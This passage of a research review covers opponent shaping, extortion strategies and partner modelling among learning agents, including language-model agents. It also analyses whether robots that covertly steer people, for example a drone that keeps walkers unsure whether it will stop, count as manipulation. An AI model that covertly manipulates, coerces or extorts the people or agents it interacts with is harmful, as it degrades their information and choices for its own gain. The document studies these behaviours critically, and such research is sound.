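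The researchers then tested it with a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower, and the drone repeatedly crossed their path. Under the original policy, the drone gave way whenever someone came within a fixed distance. Under the new policy, it switched at random between giving way early and late. Each person made 25 crossings under each policy, and the drone spent significantly less time backing up under the new one (t(327) = 13.02).

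That test treated crossings as independent, and it implies 328 pairs, although 11 people making 25 crossings each would supply only 275. If each person contributed equally, a test on one average per person would still give a t of at least 2.3, just enough for significance. The measure is a larger problem, because some of the difference may come from the drone's own rule. A drone that sometimes gives way late will back up less on those crossings even if people walk as before.

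The study is also weak evidence about lasting influence. The original drone backed up more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The unpredictable drone may have been more influential from the start without being any better at preventing a decline in influence.

A later experiment, reported by Sagheb and colleagues in 2025, gives clearer evidence. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of the robot car, with 30 encounters per version on a highway and 30 at an intersection. The first version used the original game, the second added noise to it, and the third kept a distribution over both the driver's current strategy and the rule by which that strategy changes. All three influenced drivers at first, but only the third still did at the end, so adding noise was not enough to sustain the influence.

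The tests on driving again treated every encounter as independent, but the survey results, which count each driver once, are consistent with those tests. Drivers found the third car harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. They also had fewer collisions with it at the intersection.

In both the driving and drone studies, people lost something by giving way. A cook loses nothing by using a plate that is within reach, so this kind of influence might last longer. Each person played only about three short games with each agent, which is too few to tell whether it does. RILI's tower study was longer, but its participants weren't free to adapt.

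### The objection that this is manipulation

The robot in these experiments influences people without their asking it to and without telling them, and it does so to increase its own reward. Many people would call this manipulation if a person did it.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss Henry Ashton's test for intent, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The table applies the four elements to the unpredictable drone.

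| Element | What it requires | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person increases the system's reward | Yes, it crosses faster when people wait |
| Intent | The system acts on a plan for how its behaviour affects its objective | Yes, it plans with an explicit model of people's responses |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Largely, since people see it advance but can't tell what it is aiming for |
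| Harm | The person would have been better off without the action | Slightly, since waiting delays their tower |

Other definitions give less weight to harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interprets the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques" using only incentives, intent and covertness, and the drone meets all three criteria. Susser and colleagues, whose definition Carroll and colleagues quote, also require the manipulator to exploit a weakness in someone's decision-making. It is less clear that the drone does this, because waiting for a drone that might not stop is sensible.

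*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, and treats deliberately causing false beliefs as a special case. The walkers can still reason, but the drone tries to give them worse information. It always has a penalty for collisions, so lowering someone's confidence that it cares about them from 90% to 50% makes their belief less accurate. Sagheb and colleagues write that such robots "may mislead humans". The drone therefore counts as manipulative under most of these definitions, though the harm is small.

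Intent is harder to establish for Hong and colleagues' agent, because its network has no explicit plan to inspect. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system changes its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence. The agent blocks the onions only while its partner wants them, which is some evidence that it does. Blocking is closer to coercion than to trickery, since the partner can see the obstacle but not the reason for it. Micah Carroll, one of the paper's lead authors, told Science News Explores that an AI that blocked people's access to other places or to information could be dangerous even if it meant well.

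### When the replies work

Hong and colleagues' agent can be defended because both cooks earn the same score, so steering that raises the agent's reward also raises its partner's. This defence doesn't apply to the robot car. Apart from collisions, the car receives −v and the driver receives v, so the driver loses whatever the car gains by slowing the driver.

Another defence is that people make mistakes and an agent can help them do better. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation forms that register people unless they opt out. These defaults work through inertia, and whether they harm anyone is disputed. In the kitchen, however, the partner's only mistake was not knowing a rule that the researchers had withheld and that an agent able to talk could have explained.

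This defence also fails when rewards differ, because the agent can no longer use its own reward to identify the person's mistakes. Overtaking the robot car, for example, is good for the driver even though it is bad for the car. The agent could still help if it knew what the driver wanted, but it would then have to pursue the driver's goals even where they conflicted with its own. Hong and colleagues warn that influence in pursuit of the wrong objective can make people's performance worse, and give the example of recommender systems that keep people on social media for longer than is good for them.

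The third defence is that any agent acting near people affects them, which is the opening point of Sagheb and colleagues' 2022 paper. This is true whatever the agent is rewarded for. Other drivers will respond to a car wherever it is on the road, for example. But the defence justifies only the effects that an agent can't avoid, and a drone can cross a room without being rewarded for keeping people unsure whether it will stop.

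Designers can also partly control how much an agent tries to influence others. Carroll and colleagues point out that longer planning horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate, and that designers can train it to ignore its effects on people. LILI's "no influence" variant is a partial example. It had no incentive to change what its opponent did next, but its blocks still affected the next shot.

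If the cooks were told about the tomato bonus, they would probably go for the tomatoes, and the agent would have no need to block the onions. But walkers who knew that the drone gives way to anyone who keeps walking would probably stop waiting for it.

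## Inferring co-players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the agents described so far tried to influence a partner that wasn't trying to influence them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that two learning agents can both end up better off when each tries to influence the other. Their agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they had to work out from the moves alone who they were playing, but ended up defecting when they were told in advance.

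### Payoffs and extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs that Weis and colleagues used, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. In a single round, defecting therefore earns a player 1 point more whatever the other player does, but if both defect, they get 0 each instead of the 1 point each they would get by cooperating.

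Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because each player can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and with probability q after it defects. Cooperating costs the agent 1 now and brings it an extra 2(p − q) in the next round, on average, so it pays if

p − q > ½.

Against tit-for-tat, which has p = 1 and q = 0, the agent earns more reward by cooperating than by defecting, but this is never true against a player who ignores the agent's moves. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, cooperating is better in only one case in eight. This helps explain why two learners that start with random strategies and treat each other as part of the environment usually end up defecting.

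A player can also use conditional cooperation to take an unfair share. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered simple strategies that do this reliably, which *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes as allowing the "manipulation and extortion of opponents". For example, an extorter might cooperate three times in four after its partner cooperates and always defect after its partner defects. A partner who always cooperates then averages 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5 per round, while the extorter averages 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. If the partner always defects, both get 0. The partner's best response is to cooperate every time, even though the extorter gets two and a half times as much.

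The ratio stays the same if the partner cooperates in only some rounds. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* calls it χ, the amount the extorter gains for each unit its partner gains. A greedier extorter could reciprocate only slightly more than half of its partner's cooperation. Its average would approach 1.5 and its partner's would approach 0. At 0, the partner would have no reason to cooperate.

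Extortion can also work against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the games were long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extorters finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given.

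### Shaping how an opponent learns

An extorter makes cooperation its partner's best response and relies on the partner to discover this. Opponent shaping accounts for how the partner learns, so that each update moves the partner towards behaviour that benefits the shaper.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. An ordinary "naive" learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to increase its return V₁ against the opponent's current parameters θ₂. LOLA instead increases the return it would get after the opponent's next update, which it assumes will be one naive step. The rule is

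θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each agent's parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. The first gradient term is the naive update. The second combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's parameters with how agent 1's own parameters affect the direction of that change. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains if agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2 learns to cooperate more if agent 1 rewards cooperation and punishes defection. LOLA therefore learns to reciprocate.

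Foerster and colleagues used payoffs 2 lower than those in the table, so the figures here are their results plus 2. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 per round, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the naive learner 0.46.

LOLA needs the opponent's payoffs and learning rule, and either the opponent's parameters or a model fitted to the opponent's actions. Fitting a model made cooperation less reliable in the Coin Game, where a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is of their colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With fitted models, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% that would result from ignoring colour.

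Two LOLA agents also wrongly treat each other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its opponent without adapting in return. This can lead to large losses in Chicken, where two drivers who both go straight lose 100 each. Each LOLA agent drives straight to make the other swerve, and the pair averaged −85.96 in tests by Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022).

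Lu and colleagues' own method, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS), treats each whole game as one step of a "meta-game" instead of differentiating through the opponent's learning. At each step, a meta-policy chooses the strategy for the next game, and the opponent then updates. Standard reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm trains the meta-policy to maximise the total reward over 100 updates, so M-FOS can accept early losses to shape its opponent for later games.

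Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged 1.49 on the scale of the table, and the learner averaged −0.14, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 0 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switched repeatedly between an extortion-like strategy and defection. It could push the learner below 0 because the learner can't find its best response in a single update. When Lu and colleagues replaced the learner with an opponent that saw each new strategy in advance and responded almost perfectly, M-FOS settled on a strategy close to standard extortion and earned 1.29. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) presents LOLA and M-FOS as examples of learning agents rediscovering strategies known from game theory.

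Two M-FOS agents cooperated and earned 0.99 each, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. The agents therefore learned to exploit before they learned to cooperate. The same sequence reappears in the work of Weis and colleagues.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies M-FOS into a single recurrent network called SHAPER. The network's memory persists from one game to the next while the opponent learns, so it can track the moves within the current game and the changes between games.

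| Method | What it uses about the other agent | What it assumes about the other's learning | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its payoffs, and its parameters or a fitted model of them | One naive gradient step | One update |
| M-FOS | Its current strategy in matrix games, or the effects of its past actions in the Coin Game | No specific rule, but it updates between games | 100 updates in the prisoner's dilemma |
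| SHAPER | Only what the agent itself observes | The same as M-FOS | All the updates during a trial |

M-FOS and SHAPER avoid LOLA's assumption about the learning rule, but they divide agents into naive learners, which update after every game, and shapers, which keep their own weights fixed until they have seen a naive learner make many updates. Two agents of the same kind don't naturally fit this division, so M-FOS needed a special training schedule to cooperate with itself.

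### Learning to cooperate in a mixed pool

Weis and colleagues removed the division between naive learners and shapers by having each agent play both roles. Their agents are recurrent networks that read the whole game so far, so they can adapt to an opponent within a game while their weights stay the same. The weights change more slowly, between batches of games. An agent can therefore act like a naive learner during a game and like a shaper over the course of training.

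Each game lasts 100 rounds. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it has.

The researchers tried two learning algorithms. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that treats the other agent as part of the environment. The other was their own Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the next observation, reward and action. PPI uses the network to imagine the next 15 rounds after each possible action, and then chooses actions according to

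π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β Q(x, a)).

Here x is the game so far, p is the network's prediction of what the agent will do, and Q is the average imagined reward. With the paper's β of 0.01, an imagined advantage of 10 points multiplies the odds of choosing an action over the alternative by about 1.1. The network then retrains on games played with this slightly better policy, and the process repeats 30 times.

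The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms. Weis and colleagues attribute this to a chain of effects and tested the links separately.

First, agents learn to identify an opponent and respond to it by training against a varied pool. No single way of playing works against every fixed strategy, because always defecting misses the chance to cooperate with reciprocators and always cooperating loses to everyone else. A PPI agent trained only against the fixed strategies quickly found the best response to each test opponent during the game.

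Second, an agent that adapts in this way can be extorted. The researchers froze the agent from the first test and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unfair terms. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but less than the 1 for mutual cooperation. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, but its play was irregular. Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complicated weakness in its particular opponent, so the PPI result is cleaner evidence of extortion.

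Third, two extorters push each other towards cooperation, although two extorters with fixed strategies would soon stop cooperating. This happens because extortion makes cooperation profitable for whoever faces it. Suppose agents A and B both cooperate in the first round and then each reciprocate some share of the other's cooperation, but never forgive a defection. Their expected totals over 100 rounds are as follows.

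| Share A repays | Share B repays | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¾ | ¾ | 4 | 4 |
| ¾ | All | 9 | 6 |
| All | All | 100 | 100 |

If B starts to repay everything, it gains 2, although A gains more. A then has a much stronger reason to do the same. Repaying less than three quarters would have left B with less than 4, so each agent's self-interest favours cooperation.

When Weis and colleagues paired two PPI extorters, the agents cooperated more as each game went on, and the weight updates then reinforced that cooperation. A2C extorters also moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection. The third link therefore depends on the training algorithm, even though A2C agents did cooperate in the full mixed pool.

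The full experiment showed signs of the same process. Partway through training, agents of both kinds began games with other learners by trying to extort them, and cooperation then rose. The agents mostly defected when they recognised a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate.

### Why more information leads to defection

In one ablation, agents received a description of their opponent before the first round. This was a list of exact probabilities for a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros that served as a label for another learning agent. In a second ablation, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only with another learner. Each change led to mutual defection with both algorithms.

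The second result is the familiar one for two independent learners. Agents that never meet a varied set of opponents have no reason to learn to respond to them, and an opponent that doesn't respond gives nobody a reason to cooperate. (For PPI, this ablation also replaced the initial training data with random moves, but A2C had no such data and defected too.)

Labeling which opponents are learners has nearly the same effect as removing the pool of fixed strategies. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate policy for those games, so what it learned from the fixed strategies doesn't have to carry over. It can defect against learners without losing anything against reciprocators. Without the label, defecting against every opponent in the opening rounds would miss the chance to cooperate with reciprocators, so the agent has to find out how its opponent reacts. Another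 learner can take advantage of this by rewarding cooperation.

Knowing a fixed strategy's probabilities can only help an agent playing against it. The label does harm here because the other learner is adapting to how the agent responds, and the label removes the response that made cooperation worth learning. Weis and colleagues gave the label to all the learners, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only one had it, though that agent might well use it to exploit the others.

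### Comparison with an explicit latent strategy

These agents have no separate vector z. They keep whatever they infer about an opponent in the network's memory, mixed with everything else the network needs. A2C trains on reward alone. PPI also learns to predict the next observation, which includes the opponent's last move, so this objective acts as a decoder. Both algorithms produced cooperation in the mixed pool, so a decoder doesn't seem essential in a game this small.

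An explicit z lets a designer group its values into types of partner, as TALENTS does, or replace one value with another to see what changes. The evidence for inference here is that agents behave differently against different opponents. Other researchers have tested directly whether they can read information about a partner from such a memory.

I don't think the first ablation shows that an explicit z prevents cooperation, because the agent was given a label instead of inferring z from the opponent's behaviour. The label is exactly the sort of vector that an encoder is trained to estimate, and in earlier experiments an agent with this information was an oracle that usually marked the upper limit. But the label is fixed before the first move, so the opponent can't change it. An inferred z would change if the opponent started to reciprocate, and the opponent could exploit that just as it exploits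 an adapting memory. A latent-strategy method might therefore cooperate in the mixed pool, but Weis and colleagues didn't test one.

Researchers also disagree about whether influence through an explicit latent, as in LILI, counts as shaping. Weis and colleagues list LILI among the methods that shape how others learn, while Lu and colleagues write that such methods can't. LILI's long-term return rewards it for changing what its opponent does next. But most of its experiments used programmed opponents that changed strategy by a fixed rule, whereas M-FOS faced opponents that were improving their own returns. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proposes a third target, the beliefs that an opponent forms about others. The method improved behaviour in controlled games but was sensitive to training details in more complex games with hidden roles.

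### Limits of the mixed-pool result

Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large language models, which also adapt to their context and train on varied behaviour. But their evidence comes from one game with two actions and from networks with 128 memory units. The pool also covers this game's strategies unusually well, because five probabilities describe any player who remembers only the last round. A short list of numbers could not describe every strategy in a task such as negotiating a contract.

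In more complicated settings, it may also not be obvious whether there is a dilemma at all. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) uses a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. With the original settings, even extreme rewards for green investment barely changed the outcome. The researchers had to make spending on mitigation 70 times as effective before private and collective interests clearly diverged. With that change, a different shaping method produced the greatest total wealth of the methods they compared, which suggests that shaping can be useful beyond two-action games. The paper doesn't test whether a varied pool of co-players would be enough.

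The fixed length of the games could also matter. If both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues regard 100 rounds as long enough for networks of this size to behave as though the game had no end, but a more capable agent could count the rounds.

The most serious limitation is that cooperation depends on each agent being exploitable. An agent learns to respond to whatever its opponent rewards, which is how the extorters in the second test took an unfair share. In training, the agents pressure each other about equally, but afterward a cooperative agent could meet an extorter that doesn't adapt to it. The researchers trained their extorters only against agents from the first test, so it isn't clear how well the final agents would resist one.

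One possible defence is to refuse unfair terms. An extorter gets nothing from a partner who keeps defecting, so if the extorter is also learning, it has a reason to offer something fairer. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies of this kind. An agent is unlikely to learn them against the fixed half of Weis and colleagues' pool, because refusing a fixed extorter only loses reward.

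### Shaping among language-model agents

Larger networks can be exploited. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. The resulting method, ShapeLLM, gives the model a prompt containing a description of the game, the last moves and a running count of past outcomes. The count replaces SHAPER's persistent memory. Each trial has five games of 20 rounds. The opponent, a copy of the same model, updates after every game, while the shaper updates only after the trial.

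The researchers used five games. In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In the stag hunt, players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. The last row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper, but not its opponent, gets 6 for mutual cooperation.

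| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with bonus | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper's score in the first result is too high to come from extortion. An extorter has to leave its partner with at least 1, the score the partner could get by defecting, and this limits the extorter to about 3.67. Here the opponent cooperated almost every time while the shaper defected. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it towards zero. By then, the opponent was probably defecting so rarely that it had little chance to learn that defecting would raise its score. The scores come from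 games played after training, so they don't show how long the opponent would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

Extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current game, both still got 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the better-informed learner got 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but when the researchers changed the words for the opponent's actions, which also changed its starting behaviour, the scores were 1.00 and 3.00. A ShapeLLM agent still got its preferred outcome against an opponent with the same action words.

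The results in the last two rows are more encouraging because they show that shaping can help the opponent when the shaper's interests allow it. In the stag hunt, the shaper led its opponent to the outcome that was best for both. In the modified dilemma, the shaper had a direct reason to want mutual cooperation, and its opponent mostly cooperated even though it could have gained by defecting. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues always paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they didn't test whether two language-model shapers would push each other towards cooperation. Their agents also chose single words from a fixed list and couldn't negotiate.

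### A learned rule for shaping

In M-FOS and SHAPER, the same network determines how to shape the opponent and controls the agent's play. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these jobs. Its method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating the agent's policy. The policy starts from random values against each new opponent, so any shaping has to come from the rule.

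After each 20-round match, the rule takes as input four statistics for each situation the policy distinguishes, such as "both cooperated last time": how often the situation came up, how often the opponent cooperated in it, how likely the agent was to cooperate, and the agent's average reward. It also uses the agent's own payoffs and a memory of earlier matches. For each situation, it outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the agent adds to its log-odds of cooperating. A change of +1 would raise a 50% chance of cooperating to 73%. The rule uses the opponent's moves but, unlike LOLA, doesn't need the opponent's payoffs, parameters or learning rule.

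Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise reward over 100 matches against naive learners, copies of itself and fixed strategies. Later they added opponents trained to exploit it. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a defector facing a cooperator gets a reward of 5. After 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

A test shows that this depended on DUOS changing its policy over time. The researchers froze its final policy and had the same naive learner play against it from the first match. The learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS earned 1.37 per round in the last match, down from 4.39. The final policy exploits cooperation that earlier policies had encouraged. This drop is stronger evidence of shaping than a high score, which could also come from a good fixed strategy.

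Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, reached 99.8% cooperation. This has a simpler explanation than the mutual cooperation between Weis and colleagues' agents, each of which maximised only its own reward. When copies of DUOS played each other in training, Lee and colleagues credited both with the average of their two rewards. DUOS therefore gained nothing by exploiting a copy, and cooperation followed directly from the objective.

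In a tournament with eight other methods, DUOS had the highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma, 2.18 per round, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It would still have come first, by a smaller margin, if the naive learner were left out of every method's average. The 2.18 average is well below the 3 that two cooperators would each get, so most pairings of different methods failed to establish steady cooperation.

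The learned rule was less successful in the Coin Game, where it could only scale an ordinary learning step up or down. It learned to leave the step almost unchanged, so DUOS was in effect a naive learner. DUOS came third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS.

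## Partner models that appear without being trained for

Weis and colleagues used their agents' play to judge what the agents had inferred about an opponent. Mon-Williams and colleagues looked for information about a partner directly in a recurrent network's memory. They trained an ordinary recurrent agent, with no encoder or decoder, to play Overcooked. Its only objective was to deliver soup.

### A cook that assigns its partner's work

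The partner can do two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup, and has a separate pre-trained network for each. Partners differ only in how often they can act. For example, one might act every two time steps when preparing ingredients but every eight when serving. The ego agent meets a new partner in each 400-step episode and doesn't know its speeds, but has an extra action that sets which subtask the partner works on.

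At each step, the agent combines its current observation o_t with its previous memory to produce a new one,

h_t = GRU(o_t, h_(t−1)),

where GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a standard type of recurrent network and h_t is a list of 128 numbers. The policy chooses its action from h_t.

The extra action lets an agent benefit from recognising its partner, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half of all partners have the speeds above and the other half have them reversed. Over 400 steps, a partner makes 200 moves at its faster subtask or 50 at its slower one. An agent that always assigns the same subtask gets 125 moves on average, while one that recognises its partner gets 200. If the partner instead splits its time equally between the subtasks on a fixed schedule, it makes 125 moves whether or not the agent recognises it.

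Whether the agent takes its partner into account also depends on its own speed. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made it faster, it learned to cook without regard to its partner's abilities, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn at all. They deliberately chose a speed in between, at which knowing the partner would help.

The agent earned more reward than both a memoryless network and a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It also matched partners to their faster subtask more consistently. For each of the five small kitchens, the researchers kept the best of five training runs, so the results don't show how well this training usually works. Some of the single-partner agent's shortfall may also be largely unrelated to recognising partners, since Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar situations alone can greatly lower performance in Overcooked.

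In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent began assigning the new partner mostly to the subtask that partner did faster, and soup production recovered. TALENTS handles such swaps with an explicit rule for revising its guess about the partner. This agent learned to handle them from reward, but it had practice, because about half of its training episodes included a swap at an unpredictable moment.

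### Reading the memory with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity after the network itself has finished learning. Here it gives each possible partner speed k a score,

score_k = w_k · h + b_k,

and converts the scores to probabilities. Training adjusts only the weights w_k and the constants b_k. The probe can do little computation of its own, so if it predicts the speed well, the memory h must already contain that information in a fairly direct form.

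Mon-Williams and colleagues averaged each agent's memory from the start of an episode up to a given step and trained separate probes to predict speed on the two subtasks. At the start, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose during the episode and was highest for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign them subtasks. It was lowest for an agent that had trained with equally varied partners but couldn't assign subtasks, lower even than for the agent trained with a single partner.

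The single-partner agent had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, so its result suggests that some of the information gets into memory without any partner modelling. For example, a fast partner fills the pot sooner, so a network that only tracks the pot will have a different average memory with that partner. Random numbers are a weak control because they contain no trace of the game. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues used a better control, an untrained encoder, in their tests of MIX. A probe of that encoder stayed near chance in Kuhn poker, so essentially all the information about the opponent in that game came from training. Mon-Williams and colleagues don't report a test with an untrained network.

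The probes also had an easier task than the agent. The researchers recorded 20 episodes with each of 46 partners, then trained each probe on 16 episodes per partner and tested it on the other four. The probe had therefore seen every test partner before, even when the agent hadn't. A stricter test would leave some speeds out of the probe's training data and check whether the probe placed them correctly between the others.

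Part of the difference between the agents with and without control may simply come from how early they could observe the partner on both subtasks. When the agent couldn't assign work, the partner changed subtasks only once, halfway through, so until then the agent couldn't see how fast the partner was at the other subtask. Any agent in control, including the one trained with a single partner, could try the partner on both early on. Control gives an agent both a reason to learn about its partner and more opportunity to do so, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

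### From information to use

"Influence" in this study means giving an order that the partner always obeys. Unlike LILI's hockey opponent, the partner has no reactions to discover, and an order takes effect at once. The study therefore doesn't show that an agent will learn to model a partner it has to persuade.

Nor does a successful probe show that the agent uses the information the probe finds. The agent's assignments do depend on how fast the partner is, so something correlated with speed must affect its choices. But that could be a different part of its memory, or simply the current state of the kitchen. A direct test would alter the memory during play:

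h' = h + αw,

where w is the probe's direction for "fast at serving" and α sets the size of the change. If the agent then assigned more serving to a partner that was slow at it, this would be good evidence that it relies on that part of its memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't try this.

Similar tests on other networks have given mixed results. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed the plans of an agent that plays Sokoban, a single-player box-pushing puzzle, by adding vectors that their probes had learned, which steered it towards a longer route. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, a blog post inspired by that work, describes a similar test with two agents, each of which has to reach the end of one of three corridors without colliding with the other. After five steps, a probe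 could identify the partner's corridor with a score of 0.90 out of 1, up from the chance level of 0.34 at the start. Adding the probe's vector to the agent's memory barely changed its behaviour, and for two of the three corridors it had no more effect than a random vector.

According to the blog post, the intervention may have failed because the direction that best predicts the partner's goal is not the one the policy responds to. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the agent ignored its partner's goal. The two agents also shared one set of weights, so the probe may have picked up how the agent represents its own goals.

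Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, show the same divide. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers trained transformers to predict sequences produced by interacting agents. When they replaced the internal representation of an agent's beliefs with one from a different sequence, the predictions changed to fit that sequence and were almost as accurate as usual. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that changing a language model's internal beliefs, such as its estimate of the strength of an opponent's poker hand, had only a weak effect on its actions. Unlike a network trained to predict agents, which has to use the information it contains about them, a network that chooses actions can contain the same information without acting on it.

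### Cooking without seeing the partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which receive only their own position, the direction they are facing and what they are holding. Such an agent can still learn something about its partner. For example, if it takes a dish to the pot and gets soup, someone must have filled the pot.

The partners in this experiment only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. Blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. Those trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and memoryless ones 1.08.

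The memoryless agent's score is weak evidence about partner modelling, because an agent that can't see the pot or remember what it put there would do badly with any partner. The single-partner agent, which delivered about 40% fewer soups, is a more useful comparison. Even so, the six test partners acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, so an agent only had to tell competent partners from nearly useless ones. The paper reports no probes of the blind agents' memories, so the evidence that they model their partners comes from scores alone.

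This experiment also complicates the claim about control, because the agent apparently adapted to its partner even though it had no subtask to assign. Control over a partner's work is probably just one thing that makes the partner's ability relevant. That ability also matters when an agent has to decide whether to fetch the onions itself.

All of these results come from Overcooked and concern a partner's abilities, not the goals or beliefs that theory of mind in the strict sense involves.

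### Explicit models against plain memory

Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't include an agent with an explicit partner model, so we can't tell from their study whether such an agent would have done better. LIAM beat a recurrent agent without a partner model, but both were playing with the ten partners they had trained with.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, provides a closer comparison. It compares LIAM and MeLIBA with a plain recurrent network trained only on reward. MeLIBA, like ToMnet, learns separate vectors for a partner's character and current mental state. The three agents compared use the same recurrent policy architecture, train for the same number of steps with the same pools of partners, and are tested with unfamiliar partners. The researchers tuned each method separately, trying up to 140 settings per task.

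| Task | Result with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|
| Level-based foraging, two grid sizes | All three about equal |
| Mini Hanabi | Plain memory clearly ahead of both explicit models |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | MeLIBA clearly first, then LIAM, then plain memory |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | MeLIBA clearly ahead of LIAM and plain memory |

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The paper shows the size of each difference only in a chart, averaged over five training runs. It is also inconsistent about whether the advantage in Overcooked requires the more varied of its two training pools.

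*JaxAHT* suggests that explicit models help when partners have distinct roles. Some of its Overcooked partners only fetch onions and others only handle plates, so the best response changes sharply from one partner to the next. Plain memory seemed sufficient for Mon-Williams and colleagues, perhaps because their agent could assign the partner's role and only had to learn how well the partner performed it.

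The paper's hypothesis for Mini Hanabi is that learning to predict the partner interferes with learning to earn reward. LIAM's original design prevents the two objectives from competing for the same weights, but a latent vector that changes as the encoder learns could still make the policy harder to learn.

Other comparisons favour explicit models but change more than one thing at a time. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, gave a recurrent agent a second memory, trained to predict where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. The table compares their method, PIP, with GAMMA and GOAT when partnered with 12 new simulated agents in kitchens where each cook sees only its surroundings.

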